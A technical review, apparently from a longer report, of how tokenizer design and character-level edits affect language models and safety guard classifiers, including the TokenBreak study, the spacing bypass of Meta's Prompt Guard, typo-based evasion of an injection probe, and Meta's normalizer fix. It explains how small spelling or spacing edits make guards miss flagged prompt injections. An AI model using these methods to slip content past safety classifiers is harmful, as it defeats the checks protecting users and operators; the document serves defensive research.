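Even a clear gap between families would be hard to interpret, because the set contains only one WordPiece tokenizer and one real Unigram tokenizer, and each also has its own vocabulary, word-splitting rules and normalizer. The mBERT vocabulary has 110,000 pieces covering many languages, so it isn't a close substitute for the 30,000-piece English vocabulary that a guard built on the original BERT would use.

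### Added letters

The last two columns of the table fit the theory in the previous section better, because both involve extra letters. In theory, an extra final letter should do WordPiece little harm, and this holds for "capitall" and "Japane". mBERT's tokenizer splits them into "capital" + "##l" and "Japan" + "##e", and XGLM's also keeps "capital" and "Japan" intact. Most of the other tokenizers produce "capit" + "all" and "Jap" + "ane".

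On old spellings, accuracy only partly tracks whether the tokenizer keeps words whole. The mBERT version, which does, drops by 0.11, against an average of 0.23 for the ten BPE versions. But the XGLM version also keeps the words whole and drops by 0.18, while the GPT-4o version drops by only 0.08 despite using BPE. On repeated letters, the XGLM version has the smallest drop, 0.08, compared with 0.18 for the mBERT version and an average of 0.24 for the BPE versions.

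These differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they rest on few questions. The English part has 1,180 altered questions of 42 kinds, an average of 28 per kind, so one more wrong answer raises a drop by nearly 0.04. Neither column is likely to contain many stray letters at the front of a word, where WordPiece should do worst, and the noise column mostly covers letters that are swapped, replaced or missing. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the prediction that WordPiece is the most vulnerable to a letter added at the front.

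### Damage without fragmentation

ByT5's tokenizer has no whole-word tokens to fragment, but the model trained with it still lost 14 percent of its accuracy to noise, about the same as the average model. That model was trained on much less text than the others, which may have hurt its result. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the damage from noise comes from the model sometimes failing to infer what the writer meant, rather than from broken tokens.

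Another example replaces "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week. This change made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly, even though both words are single tokens and the replacement doesn't split the word into smaller pieces.

Among single tokenizer features, the normalizer had the clearest effect. When the researchers wrote questions in styled characters, such as circled or full-width letters, thirteen of the models lost between 51 and 61 percent of their accuracy. XGLM lost only 11 percent, because its normalizer turns most of these characters back into plain letters before segmentation. XGLM had the largest drop of all, 87 percent, on upside-down text, which uses characters that its normalizer does not convert.

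### Size and training

Altıntaş and colleagues found that the average drop hardly changed across the three sizes of their Llama-3.2 model, and they conclude from this that tokenizer design matters more to robustness than model size or length of training.

For noise, their own figures suggest the opposite. The drop on English noise was 0.20 for the smallest model, 0.15 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest. All three use the same tokenizer, and the 0.11 difference between the smallest and largest is larger than the difference between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers. This effect doesn't show in the average because styled characters and other special formats hurt all three sizes about equally.

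Longer training seems to help too. The researchers also tested 20 released multilingual models, which had an average drop of 0.06 on English noise, compared with 0.15 for their own fourteen. Meta's released Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same tokenizer and architecture as their version but far more training, had a drop of 0.08. Google's Gemma-2-2B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, had a drop of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for the experimental model with its tokenizer. Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the noisy questions than on the normal ones. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. But it does show that a model can read misspelled English well even with a tokenizer that had a middling result in the controlled experiment.

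### One model, many segmentations

In the other kind of experiment, the text stays the same. Zheng and colleagues bypassed the tokenizers of three instruction-tuned models, all of which use BPE, and gave them the questions from 20 standard tests in non-canonical tokenizations. (An instruction-tuned model is first trained to continue text, then trained further on requests paired with good responses. Nearly all chatbots are instruction-tuned.) In one condition, the researchers randomly broke the normal tokens into smaller ones, with every finer segmentation equally likely. In the other, they split the text into single characters.

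*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* repeats this in 27 languages with six tests and newer models. The table shows the percentage of normal performance that each model lost.

| Model | Tests | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 20, in English | 7 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 20, in English | 12 | 21 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20, in English | 27 | 38 |
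| Gemma-3 12B | 6, in 27 languages | 10 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6, in 27 languages | 11 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 6, in 27 languages | 24 | 41 |

None of these models had trained on such segmentations, so losses this small are surprising. On a set of easy school science questions, Qwen-2.5 fell from 94.4 percent correct to 92.2 percent with random segmentation and 90.8 percent with single characters. OLMo-2 fell much further on the same questions, from 85.4 percent to 48.4 percent with random segmentation and 36.4 percent with single characters.

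Finer segmentations generally do more harm. Zheng and colleagues varied the segmentation by making the tokenizer skip some of its merges, and average performance fell as the number of tokens grew. But an unusual segmentation can work better than the canonical one when the task is about the characters themselves. Llama-3.1's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5 to 73.5 percent when it received single characters. It normally receives long numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. With the groups counted from the right, as people write them, its score on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

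Llama-3.1 8B was tested in both studies, and its performance fell twice as much in the multilingual one. The tests differ, so language may not explain the whole gap, but English was also among the most stable languages when the researchers made the segmentation gradually finer. Performance tended to fall more in languages that a tokenizer already splits into many pieces. Similarly, English questions with more tokens per word under the canonical tokenization were more likely to be answered incorrectly under a random one.

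Finer segmentations are also longer, and the added length itself might lower accuracy. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* includes a test of this using segmentations at most 5 percent longer than normal. On translated science questions, accuracy still fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent in Hungarian and from 78.3 to 73.0 percent in Arabic, so the position of the splits matters as well as their number. But accuracy only went from 88.0 to 87.9 percent in English, and it rose slightly in French. Segmentations this close to the normal length probably leave most words intact, which seems to be enough to preserve accuracy in English.

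Random segmentation affected larger models somewhat less. It reduced the performance of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters by 14.6, 12.0 and 10.8 percent respectively on questions about a passage, and by 21.1, 19.9 and 16.2 percent on maths problems.

The multilingual study also tested whether additional training could remove this weakness. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 30 copies of each English science question, segmented in different ways, and tested it in all the languages. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 74.8 percent with random segmentation and from 78.3 to 81.8 percent with normal segmentation, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6 percent. Fine-tuning on 30 identical copies with normal segmentation gave 73.7 and 81.2 percent, respectively. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional training, and varying the segmentation added about one point to accuracy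 with random segmentation.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope better

Base models, which have learned only to continue text, seem at first to fail completely. Zheng and colleagues gave two model families, at each stage of their training, open-ended requests split into single characters. At most 32 percent of the words in the base models' replies were among the 10,000 most common English words. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage at which a model trains on requests and responses.

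To find out which part of that stage mattered, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, making one change each time. With the usual procedure, 79 percent of its words were on the list. The figure stayed high when they replaced the usual chat format with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels, but fell to 7 percent when they removed all marking between the request and the response. It was 18 percent when they kept the marking but replaced the request and response with two halves of a single text. The model apparently needs both a clear boundary and training on writing text that differs in kind from what came before it.

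Their explanation is that a model processes oddly segmented text as if it were badly spelled. A base model continues in the same style, so it produces more bad spelling, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in good English however the request is written.

Two small tests support this. When asked to repeat a word split into unusual tokens, the base version of Llama-3.1 8B succeeded 90.8 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 percent. The second test paired a misspelled word with a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base version was right 48.2 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 55.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. The two versions recognized the words about equally well, and neither could reliably tell an unusual segmentation from a typo, so the difference between them lay in what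 they wrote afterwards.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested whether OLMo-2 7B can read text in a random segmentation. They gave the model a Wikipedia passage segmented at random, then measured how well it predicted the same passage in its normal segmentation. A model that can read the first copy should predict the second well. Without the first copy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token was about 2.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 8 percent. With the copy, it fell to about 0.06, or 94 percent. The ability grew steadily during pretraining, before the model had seen any instruction data.

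They also compared the model's internal values for a prompt split normally with those for the same prompt split in other ways. As pretraining went on, these values became more similar in every layer examined except the last, where they grew further apart. The model thus learns to process different segmentations as much the same text, but some of the difference remains in the output.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, OLMo-2's failures with random segmentation dropped sharply at supervised fine-tuning. This seems to agree with Zheng and colleagues, but failures with normal segmentation dropped at the same stage. Jain and colleagues conclude that robustness to segmentation follows general competence and is not a separate skill. The two studies are fairly consistent if a model learns to interpret odd segmentations mostly in pretraining and then learns to respond sensibly in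 fine-tuning.

### From unusual segmentations to misspellings

A chatbot's users control the string but not how it is split into tokens. Results on non-canonical tokenizations are still relevant, because the tokenizer often splits a misspelled word into tokens that rarely appear together in the model's input. The model then has to reconstruct the word from those tokens, much as it does when a correctly spelled word is split in a non-canonical way.

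Typos should be harder for a model to handle than random segmentation. When "garden" is segmented randomly, the pieces still spell "garden" exactly, so a model that has learned the spelling of its tokens can recover the word with certainty. With "ogarden", the model also has to identify the "o" as a mistake.

Jain and colleagues found the reverse when they compared random segmentations with typos directly. They gave OLMo-2 many versions of each HumanEval task, some randomly segmented and some with typos, in which they doubled a letter or replaced it with one from a neighbouring key. However many attempts it had, the model was more likely to solve a task at least once with typos than with random segmentations. One reason may be that each typo changes only one letter and so leaves more of the text in familiar tokens, while random segmentation can break up every word it touches. Jain and colleagues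 also added typos only to the English description of each task, not the program code, so the two kinds of change may not have been equally severe.

If the result holds more widely, the segmentation experiments are a hard test of the protected model, and models that pass it should also handle an ordinary spelling change. The small average drop of 0.06 for released models under noise also suggests this. It is reasonable to assume that a current instruction-tuned model with at least 7 billion parameters will usually understand an English word with one wrong letter, however its tokenizer splits the word. The assumption is less safe for smaller models and for languages such as Hungarian or Basque. These tests also do not measure whether a model that understands a request would refuse it when it should.

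### From answers to labels

Unlike these models, a guard classifier only has to recognize the word, not write a fluent reply, so the garbled output of base models isn't evidence that a guard would fail. But a guard that classifies text in a single step can't recover if it misreads the text.

It is unclear how much writing a longer answer helps a model cope with unusual segmentation. Zheng and colleagues found that all three of their models lost more performance on multiple-choice questions, answered with only a letter, than on questions with a written answer. Llama-3.1 lost 14 percent on multiple-choice questions and 10 percent on written ones. The researchers suggest that a model writing a longer answer can soon draw on its own words, which are split normally. If so, a guard that immediately answers "safe" or "unsafe" would be affected more. But *Language Models are not Equally Robust to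 Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* reports the opposite overall, with larger losses on written answers. One of its two written tests requires the model to copy a phrase from a passage, which may be especially hard when the passage is split unusually.

A sentence-matching experiment in the same study comes closer to what a classifier does, because the model doesn't generate any text. The researchers took the values that a model computes for the last token of a sentence and used them to find the sentence's translation among many candidates. All three models found the right translation less often when the sentence was split randomly or into single characters, and accuracy fell most for high-resource European languages. This suggests that unusual segmentation can distort a model's summary of a text even when the model could still have answered a question about it. The values came from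 the final layer, where Jain and colleagues found that differences between segmentations grow during training, so an earlier layer might have given a better result, but a language-model guard also produces its verdict from the final layer.

Guards are probably more fragile than the models in these experiments, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning on a narrow set of labelled examples does little to teach a guard unusual spellings, whereas chatbots train on requests of every kind, including ones with typing errors. Second, many guards are small. Of the three Llama-3.2 models in the size comparison, the 300-million-parameter model is the closest in size to an encoder guard, and it lost 20 percent of its accuracy to English noise. The 7-billion-parameter model, which uses the same tokenizer, lost 9 percent.

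## Classifier tests: the TokenBreak results by tokenizer family

The most direct test of tokenizer types in classifiers is a June 2025 study by HiddenLayer, an AI security company. Its researchers used a technique they call TokenBreak, making small character edits to text that public classifiers had flagged and counting how often the classifiers then missed it. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025), a summary of the work, attributes the misses to the classifier's tokenizer and claims that a classifier's model family is enough to predict whether it is vulnerable to the attack. The results show a large difference between tokenizer types, but the study's design can't separate the tokenizer's effect from the effects of other factors that vary with it.

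### Nine classifiers and three tasks

The study tested nine classifiers, three each for detecting spam, toxic language and prompt injection (text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's). For each task, one classifier used a BPE tokenizer, one used WordPiece and one used Unigram. Each classifier received 1,000 samples. The table shows the percentage of each classifier's initial detections that it missed after the edits.

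| Tokenizer | Prompt injection | Spam | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 2.09 | 4.28 | 25.26 |
| WordPiece | 11.90 | 78.93 | 76.05 |
| Unigram | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Classifiers with WordPiece tokenizers lost the most on every task, and those with Unigram lost nothing. If tokenizer type were irrelevant and every order equally likely, there would be a 1 in 36 chance of all three tasks producing the same order. So tokenizer type, or something correlated with it, probably matters. The result also fits the segmentation rules, under which WordPiece loses a familiar word most easily.

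The size of the losses is much less consistent. The BPE classifier for toxicity lost a share 12 times as large as the BPE classifier for prompt injection did. RoBERTa is the only BPE family that Evans and colleagues list, so these two classifiers probably had the same tokenizer. The WordPiece classifier for prompt injection lost less than half as much as the BPE classifier for toxicity. Perhaps toxicity often depends on one or two strong words, while an injection attempt shows in the whole sentence.

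Before the edits, the injection detectors flagged only 35.6 to 62.2 percent of the samples, and the Unigram detector had the lowest rate. At those rates, the BPE detector's loss of 2.09 percent comes to at most 13 texts.

The injection samples came from Mosscap, a collection of about 280,000 prompts from a contest in which people tried to trick a language model. A month before the study appeared, HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025) put Mosscap on its "not recommended" list because the dataset is repetitive and mixes malicious and harmless prompts without labelling them. The 35.6 percent is therefore not a true detection rate, since some samples the Unigram detector passed may have been harmless and some it flagged may have been false alarms.

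The different starting rates also mean that the edits were tried on different texts for each detector. The Unigram detector may have flagged only the most blatant third of the samples, which could be easy to recognize even after an edit. Comparing the three detectors only on texts they had all flagged at first would have been fairer.

### How much the zeros can show

A result of zero failures still leaves room for a small failure rate. If a classifier's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

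(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

The Unigram injection detector had about 356 initial detections, so by the rule of three its failure rate was probably below 3/356, or roughly 0.8 percent. Mosscap's repetition weakens this bound, because near-copies of a prompt are not independent trials. If the 356 detections came from only 100 distinct prompts, the bound would be 3 percent.

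That calculation is about one classifier, but the claim is about Unigram classifiers in general, and the main test had three of them. If a share *q* of all Unigram classifiers were vulnerable, the chance of picking three that are not would be (1 − *q*)³, which is 5 percent when *q* = 0.63. The three zeros alone therefore can't rule out that more than half of Unigram classifiers would lose some detections.

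Evans and colleagues first tried the edits on many other public classifiers and found that all the ones that resisted used Unigram. This is some further evidence for the tokenizer explanation, but they don't say how many classifiers there were. They also got the explanation from this exploration, so it can't serve as an independent test.

The zeros also apply only to the kind of edit that HiddenLayer tried. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured how much random character changes alter a tokenizer's output. It counts the token additions, removals and replacements needed to turn the new sequence back into the original, then divides by the original's length. At the same level of noise, the result was 0.86 for a T5 model's Unigram tokenizer, 0.72 for WordPiece and 0.66 to 0.71 for three BPE tokenizers. By this measure, Unigram is no more stable than the others. But the measure counts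 every token equally, so a tokenizer could score badly and still keep intact the few words that a guard relies on.

Guards with Unigram tokenizers still fail under other edits. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested different character changes in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*. Of the two guards with Unigram tokenizers, Meta's Prompt Guard missed about 70 percent of the altered texts and a Protect AI detector missed about 20 percent. A third guard, built on the newer encoder ModernBERT, which uses BPE, missed 88 percent. These rates may include texts that the guards missed even before the changes.

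### What else differed between the classifiers

Each combination of tokenizer and task has only one classifier, so any other difference between the classifiers, such as vocabulary size, could also explain the results. The table uses figures from *Vocabulary-level Memory Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) for the standard versions of four encoders that Evans and colleagues discuss. The last column is the total minus the embedding table.

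| Encoder | Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Parameters (millions) | Outside the embedding table (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | WordPiece | 28,996 | 65.8 | 43.5 |
| BERT | WordPiece | 28,996 | 108.3 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa | BPE | 50,265 | 124.6 | 86.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | 128,100 | 184.4 | 86.0 |

The encoders with larger vocabularies also lost fewer detections. The effect of vocabulary size by itself is hard to tell, because a larger vocabulary contains more whole words but also more pieces that could cut across them. Network size is a less likely explanation, because BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 are equally large outside the embedding table. Only DistilBERT is clearly smaller, at about half the size.

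Letter case varies too. BERT comes in one version that lowercases all text and another that doesn't, while RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 keep capitals.

The models also differ in pretraining, which may matter more. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in hidden words, while DeBERTa-v3 learned to detect tokens that a second, smaller network had swapped. DeBERTa-v3 therefore saw a lot of slightly corrupted text before fine-tuning, which could have made it more tolerant of odd tokens. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DeBERTa-v2 learned by filling in hidden words, and Evans and colleagues report that classifiers built on it also resisted the edits.

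The labelled examples used for fine-tuning may matter just as much. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026), a follow-up by one of the TokenBreak researchers, repeats the tokenizer explanation without new measurements, but adds that classifiers have often not seen such edits in training. If so, a classifier could resist them because its training examples included many misspellings, whatever its tokenizer.

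Two classifiers from the same family can differ in robustness. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) compares an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with one that adds a second network on top, using 3,000 tweets. At the highest level of random character insertion, the ordinary classifier's F1 score fell by about 16 points, to 81.2, and the extended classifier's fell by about 13, to 85.8. Since both are built on RoBERTa, the tokenizer presumably didn't cause the gap.

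A guard may also keep its detections because it tends to flag odd spelling. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) introduces a guard whose training data included 6,474 examples with randomly inserted symbols. On Russian requests altered in this way, its false negative rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 4.1 percent on the originals. Its false alarm rate rose more steeply, from 1.6 to 8.4 percent. A guard with a stronger tendency to flag odd spelling could lose no detections in a test like HiddenLayer's, but it would also block many harmless messages with typing errors. Checking whether the Unigram classifiers did this would require making the same edits to harmless text and counting the false alarms.

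Other researchers have used designs that would remove some of these doubts. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) fine-tuned both BERT and RoBERTa on each of two toxicity datasets, so the two models can be compared after training on the same labelled examples. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) compared architectures by training encoders with the RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT designs on 100 billion tokens each, all with the same tokenizer. To test the TokenBreak claim, researchers would need to train one design with three tokenizers, then fine-tune all three versions on the same labelled examples. HiddenLayer's proposed defense comes closer to isolating the tokenizer than its main test does, because the defense leaves the guard's trained network unchanged.

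### Whether the protected model still understood the text

A missed detection matters much less if the edit also makes the text useless to the protected model. HiddenLayer checked this with three prompts, a BPE guard and a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The guard caught all three originals and missed all three edited versions, while the language model handled both versions the same way. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests led to an undesirable output. The results are evidence, as they argue, that the two models read the text differently, but three prompts can't establish how often this would happen with the thousands of samples in the main test.

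Work on other questions provides better evidence. *LiteToken* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on English text with small changes, such as misspellings, aimed at tokens that BPE creates mainly as steps towards longer ones, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues found. Text changed this way should be harder for a model to read than text with ordinary typos, but performance fell by only 1.78 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. Altıntaş and colleagues measured similarly small losses in released models. A large protected model would therefore probably have understood nearly all of HiddenLayer's edited text.

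Models differ in how well they handle severe character changes. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) inserted extra characters into test questions, evidently a much harsher change than a few typos. Llama-3.1-70B then answered 10.0 percent of the questions correctly, while a Qwen3 model less than half its size answered 43.4 percent. Larger Qwen3 models consistently did better than smaller ones. A result from a single 0.6-billion-parameter model therefore can't be generalized to all protected models, though it is more likely to understate than overstate what larger models in the same family can read.

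Tokenizer mismatch need not be the cause when a guard misses a text that the protected model understands. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) studied internal probes, which read a protected model's intermediate values. They set a prompt-injection probe on Llama-3.1-8B to give false alarms on 1 percent of harmless messages. About three common typos per message lowered the share of injections it caught by 12 percentage points, although ordinary typos left the model's replies essentially unchanged. At the typo, the values that the probe read changed direction by 43 to 56 degrees, and most of this effect faded within about ten tokens.

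The probe and the model received the same tokens here, so there was no mismatch. The probe failed because it relied on a pattern that the typos disturbed, while the model could recover the meaning in other ways. A standalone guard could fail for the same reason, so some of the BPE and WordPiece classifiers' missed detections in HiddenLayer's test may have been due to a general sensitivity to misspelling.

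### Model family as a predictor

Evans and colleagues say they could accurately predict from a classifier's family whether the edits would work. In their testing, DistilBERT classifiers were "always susceptible", and DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3 classifiers never were. The prediction works by inferring the tokenizer from the family, then the classifier's susceptibility from the tokenizer.

Inferring the tokenizer from the model family works for the five families TokenBreak lists (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3), at least for the original releases from Google, Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft. It fails for quite a few others. XLM-RoBERTa, unlike RoBERTa, uses Unigram. The first DeBERTa used GPT-2's BPE tokenizer, and according to Hugging Face the change to SentencePiece came with the second version, so it would be wrong to infer from the name "DeBERTa" that the original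 uses Unigram.

ModernBERT uses a BPE tokenizer adapted from OLMo's, although its name suggests WordPiece. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the model, notes that most recent encoders had reused BERT's tokenizer. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026) kept the architecture but replaced the tokenizer with Unigram. Its smaller models use a vocabulary of about 50,000 pieces taken from a Polish version of RoBERTa, and its larger ones use a newly trained vocabulary of 128,256. The Latvian DeBERTa-v3 model doesn't use Unigram, the usual tokenizer for DeBERTa-v3. The paper describes its tokenizer as "GPT-2–style" WordPiece, which is an odd label because GPT-2 uses BPE.

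A tokenizer is tied to a particular set of trained weights, and anyone who trains a new encoder with the same architecture can choose a different one. Checking the guard's tokenizer file to see which algorithm it specifies is therefore safer than inferring the algorithm from the architecture.

The second step, from tokenizer to exposure, is better supported for WordPiece than for BPE or Unigram. All three WordPiece classifiers lost a substantial share of their detections, and the segmentation rule gives a good reason to expect this. For BPE, "susceptible" covers losses of both 2 percent and 25 percent, which would be very different problems for a company running the guard. For Unigram, the evidence supports resistance to only one kind of edit, based on three classifiers and an unstated number of informal trials.

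As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent repeat or direct rebuttal of the nine-classifier test. Hackett and colleagues' results predate TokenBreak by two months and involve different edits, so they limit how far the Unigram result extends but don't contradict it.

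## Case report: Meta's changes to the Prompt Guard tokenizer

Meta released Prompt Guard, a small open classifier that detects attacks on language models, in July 2024. In April 2025 it released a second version whose tokenizer deletes spaces before segmentation. Both versions segment text with Unigram, so Meta changed the normalizer, not the segmentation algorithm.

### The first version

The first version of Prompt Guard is a fine-tuned mDeBERTa-v3-base, the multilingual form of Microsoft's DeBERTa-v3, according to Meta's documentation for the model, *Prompt-Guard-86M*. It sorts text into three classes: "jailbreak" for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, "injection" for commands that look out of place in a web page or other outside text, and "benign" for everything else. The "86M" in the name refers only to the parameters outside the embedding table, which has another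 192 million, more than two-thirds of the total.

In Meta's tests, Prompt Guard detected 97.5 percent of English jailbreaks from outside its training data and wrongly flagged 3.9 percent of harmless prompts. Later the same month, Robust Intelligence's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) reported that the guard caught all 450 attack prompts in a test, but only one of them when the text was oddly spaced.

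The researchers looked for the cause in the embedding table, as Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* explains (Cisco has since acquired Robust Intelligence). They compared each token's row in Prompt Guard with the same row in the original mDeBERTa. If the row's values were *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ before fine-tuning and *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ afterwards, their measure of change was

change = (|*u*₁ − *v*₁| + … + |*u*ₙ − *v*ₙ|) / *n*.

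The average over all shared tokens was less than 0.0003. Words such as "poem", "passage" and "news" changed a lot by this measure, while single English letters hardly changed.

This is roughly what one would expect from fine-tuning. Some training methods apply small corrections to every row, but otherwise a training step adjusts a row only if its token occurs in that step's examples. Letters other than "a" and "I" seldom stand alone in English, so their rows get few updates. Odd spacing produces such short pieces because the tokenizer treats each space as the start of a new word. Unigram can't return "garden" for "gar den", however probable that piece is.

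The diagnosis is plausible but probably incomplete. An embedding row that fine-tuning barely changed still holds what mDeBERTa learned in pretraining. The average change was tiny across the vocabulary, which presumably includes many words that the guard handled well. Much of what the guard learned is therefore probably in its other layers, which were trained on few words split into letters. Freezing the whole embedding table during fine-tuning would help distinguish the two explanations. If a guard trained that way still caught normally spaced attacks, unchanged rows alone could not explain the failure.

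### A fix outside the tokenizer

According to Cisco, Meta acknowledged the problem and fixed it. The documentation for DragonHPC's third-party software library, *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, describes one such fix. Before the guard processes a text, a function removes the spaces that "break apart larger tokens". The code may well come from Meta, since the library's scoring function has the same name as the one in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*.

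By that description, the function would turn "gar den" into "garden" but leave the space in "my garden". It runs by default in the library but isn't part of the model, so a developer who loaded the classifier directly would have to add it.

### Deleting the spaces

With Prompt Guard 2, Meta moved the fix into the tokenizer. hipocap's copy of Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* describes the tokenizer as modified to resist "fragmented tokens or inserted whitespace". Prompt Guard 2 is available as an 86M model built on mDeBERTa and a 22M model built on a smaller DeBERTa without multilingual pretraining. It is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of guards that Meta uses in production, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

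*Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025) lists the normalizer's settings. The normalizer first shortens each run of spaces to one space, then deletes all spaces, which makes the first step redundant. Next it applies NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that replaces many variant characters with plain ones. It then deletes spaces again, which removes the ordinary spaces that NFKC creates from some special ones, such as the non-breaking space. Finally, it repeats NFKC, and Unigram segments the remaining text.

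As a result, "now here" and "nowhere" become the same string. The guard's score for a text *x* is *g*(*N*(*x*)), where *N* is the normalizer and *g* is the rest of the guard, so any two texts with the same normalized form get the same score. "Nowhere" has six gaps between its letters, and each can contain a space or not, so the guard treats 2⁶ = 64 spacings of the word identically. Edits that only add or remove ordinary spaces cannot change the score, and the guard needs no training on them. Adding a stray letter can still change the score, because it changes the normalized string.

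The drawback is that spaces also carry meaning. "The bus is now here" and "The bus is nowhere" get the same score, although they mean opposite things. Suppose Unigram's log-probabilities are −11 for "nowhere" and −7 each for "now" and "here". Unigram then chooses "nowhere" for both sentences, since −11 is higher than the total of −14 for "now" and "here". A protected model with a typical BPE tokenizer still receives "now" and "here" as separate words in the first sentence.

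Meta's change increased the tokenizer mismatch with most protected models, but this helps the guard with oddly spaced text. Given "gar den", the protected model has to infer the word from two pieces, which a large model can usually do. The guard is much smaller, but it doesn't have to make that inference because it receives "garden" as one word.

### The cost of losing word boundaries

Deleting spaces is unusual because most tokenizers preserve them so that a program can restore the text. A guard that only outputs a label doesn't need to restore the text, but it may still need the spaces to understand it. Altıntaş and colleagues warn that even reducing each run of whitespace to one space often stops a model from understanding code, and Prompt Guard 2 removes that space too.

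Some evidence suggests that the loss is small for ordinary prose. Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024), in *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, trained encoders with standard WordPiece and with a version that doesn't mark where words begin. At about 98 million parameters, the standard encoder averaged 77.9 on eight language-understanding tasks, and the one without markers averaged 78.0. The encoder without markers was slightly worse at finding names in text (75.7 against 76.9), mostly because of a dataset full of unusual names. At 370 million parameters, the two scored the same on names.

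Prompt Guard 2 differs from the encoders Gow-Smith and colleagues tested in two ways, both of which could hurt its performance more. In their experiment, each token still belonged to a single word, as in "over", "price", "d" for "overpriced". In Prompt Guard 2, the spaces are removed, so a token can span two words, as "nowhere" does. They also trained their encoders without markers from the start, whereas mDeBERTa was trained on text in which most English words began with a marker.

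That second difference affects which rows of the embedding table the guard uses. In Microsoft's *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, which reproduces this kind of tokenizer, the normalizer runs before the step that turns spaces into word-start markers. By then Prompt Guard 2's normalizer has removed the spaces, so "my garden" yields "garden" without a marker, if the tokenizer keeps that word as one token. The guard can adapt to this less familiar form during fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have measured how well.

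### The reported improvement

According to hipocap's copy of the model card, the first version of Prompt Guard caught 21.2 percent of attacks in Meta's private set of English jailbreaks at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The new 86M model caught 97.5 percent, and the 22M model caught 88.7 percent. Meta credits the increase to a new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimize, and reports no separate result for the tokenizer.

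The new loss adds a penalty based on "energy", a quantity from research on recognizing unfamiliar inputs. If the model's raw scores for "benign" and "malicious" are *b* and *m*, the usual definition is

*E* = −log(*e*ᵇ + *e*ᵐ).

Raw scores of 8 and −8 give an energy of about −8, while 2 and −2 give about −2. Both pairs classify the prompt as benign, with probabilities of nearly 100 percent and 98 percent. Meta penalizes large negative energies on harmless prompts, so training favors the second pair. Meta does this to keep the guard from fitting the harmless training examples too closely and then misjudging new ones.

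The size of the jump also depends heavily on the measure. To get a 1 percent false alarm rate on 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold has to be high enough that only ten of them exceed it. If 15 of them score extremely high, the threshold has to be extremely high too, and the guard misses many attacks that it ranks above the other 985.

This seems to have happened with the first version. Its AUC on the same set, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, was already 0.987. One minus the AUC, here 0.013, is the share of attacks missed, averaged over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100 percent. The guard missed at least 78.8 percent of attacks at every false alarm rate up to 1 percent, which contributes at least 0.01 × 0.788, or 0.0079, to that average. This leaves at most 0.0051 for all higher rates. If the guard missed a share *s* at a 5 percent false alarm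 rate, it missed at least *s* at every rate between 1 and 5 percent, which contributes at least 0.04*s*. So *s* is at most 0.0051 / 0.04, or about 0.13.

The first version would therefore have caught at least about 87 percent of the attacks at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Most of the jump from 21.2 percent happened because a small group of harmless prompts no longer scores higher than the attacks. This fits Meta's explanation and has little to do with fragmented words.

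### Independent tests

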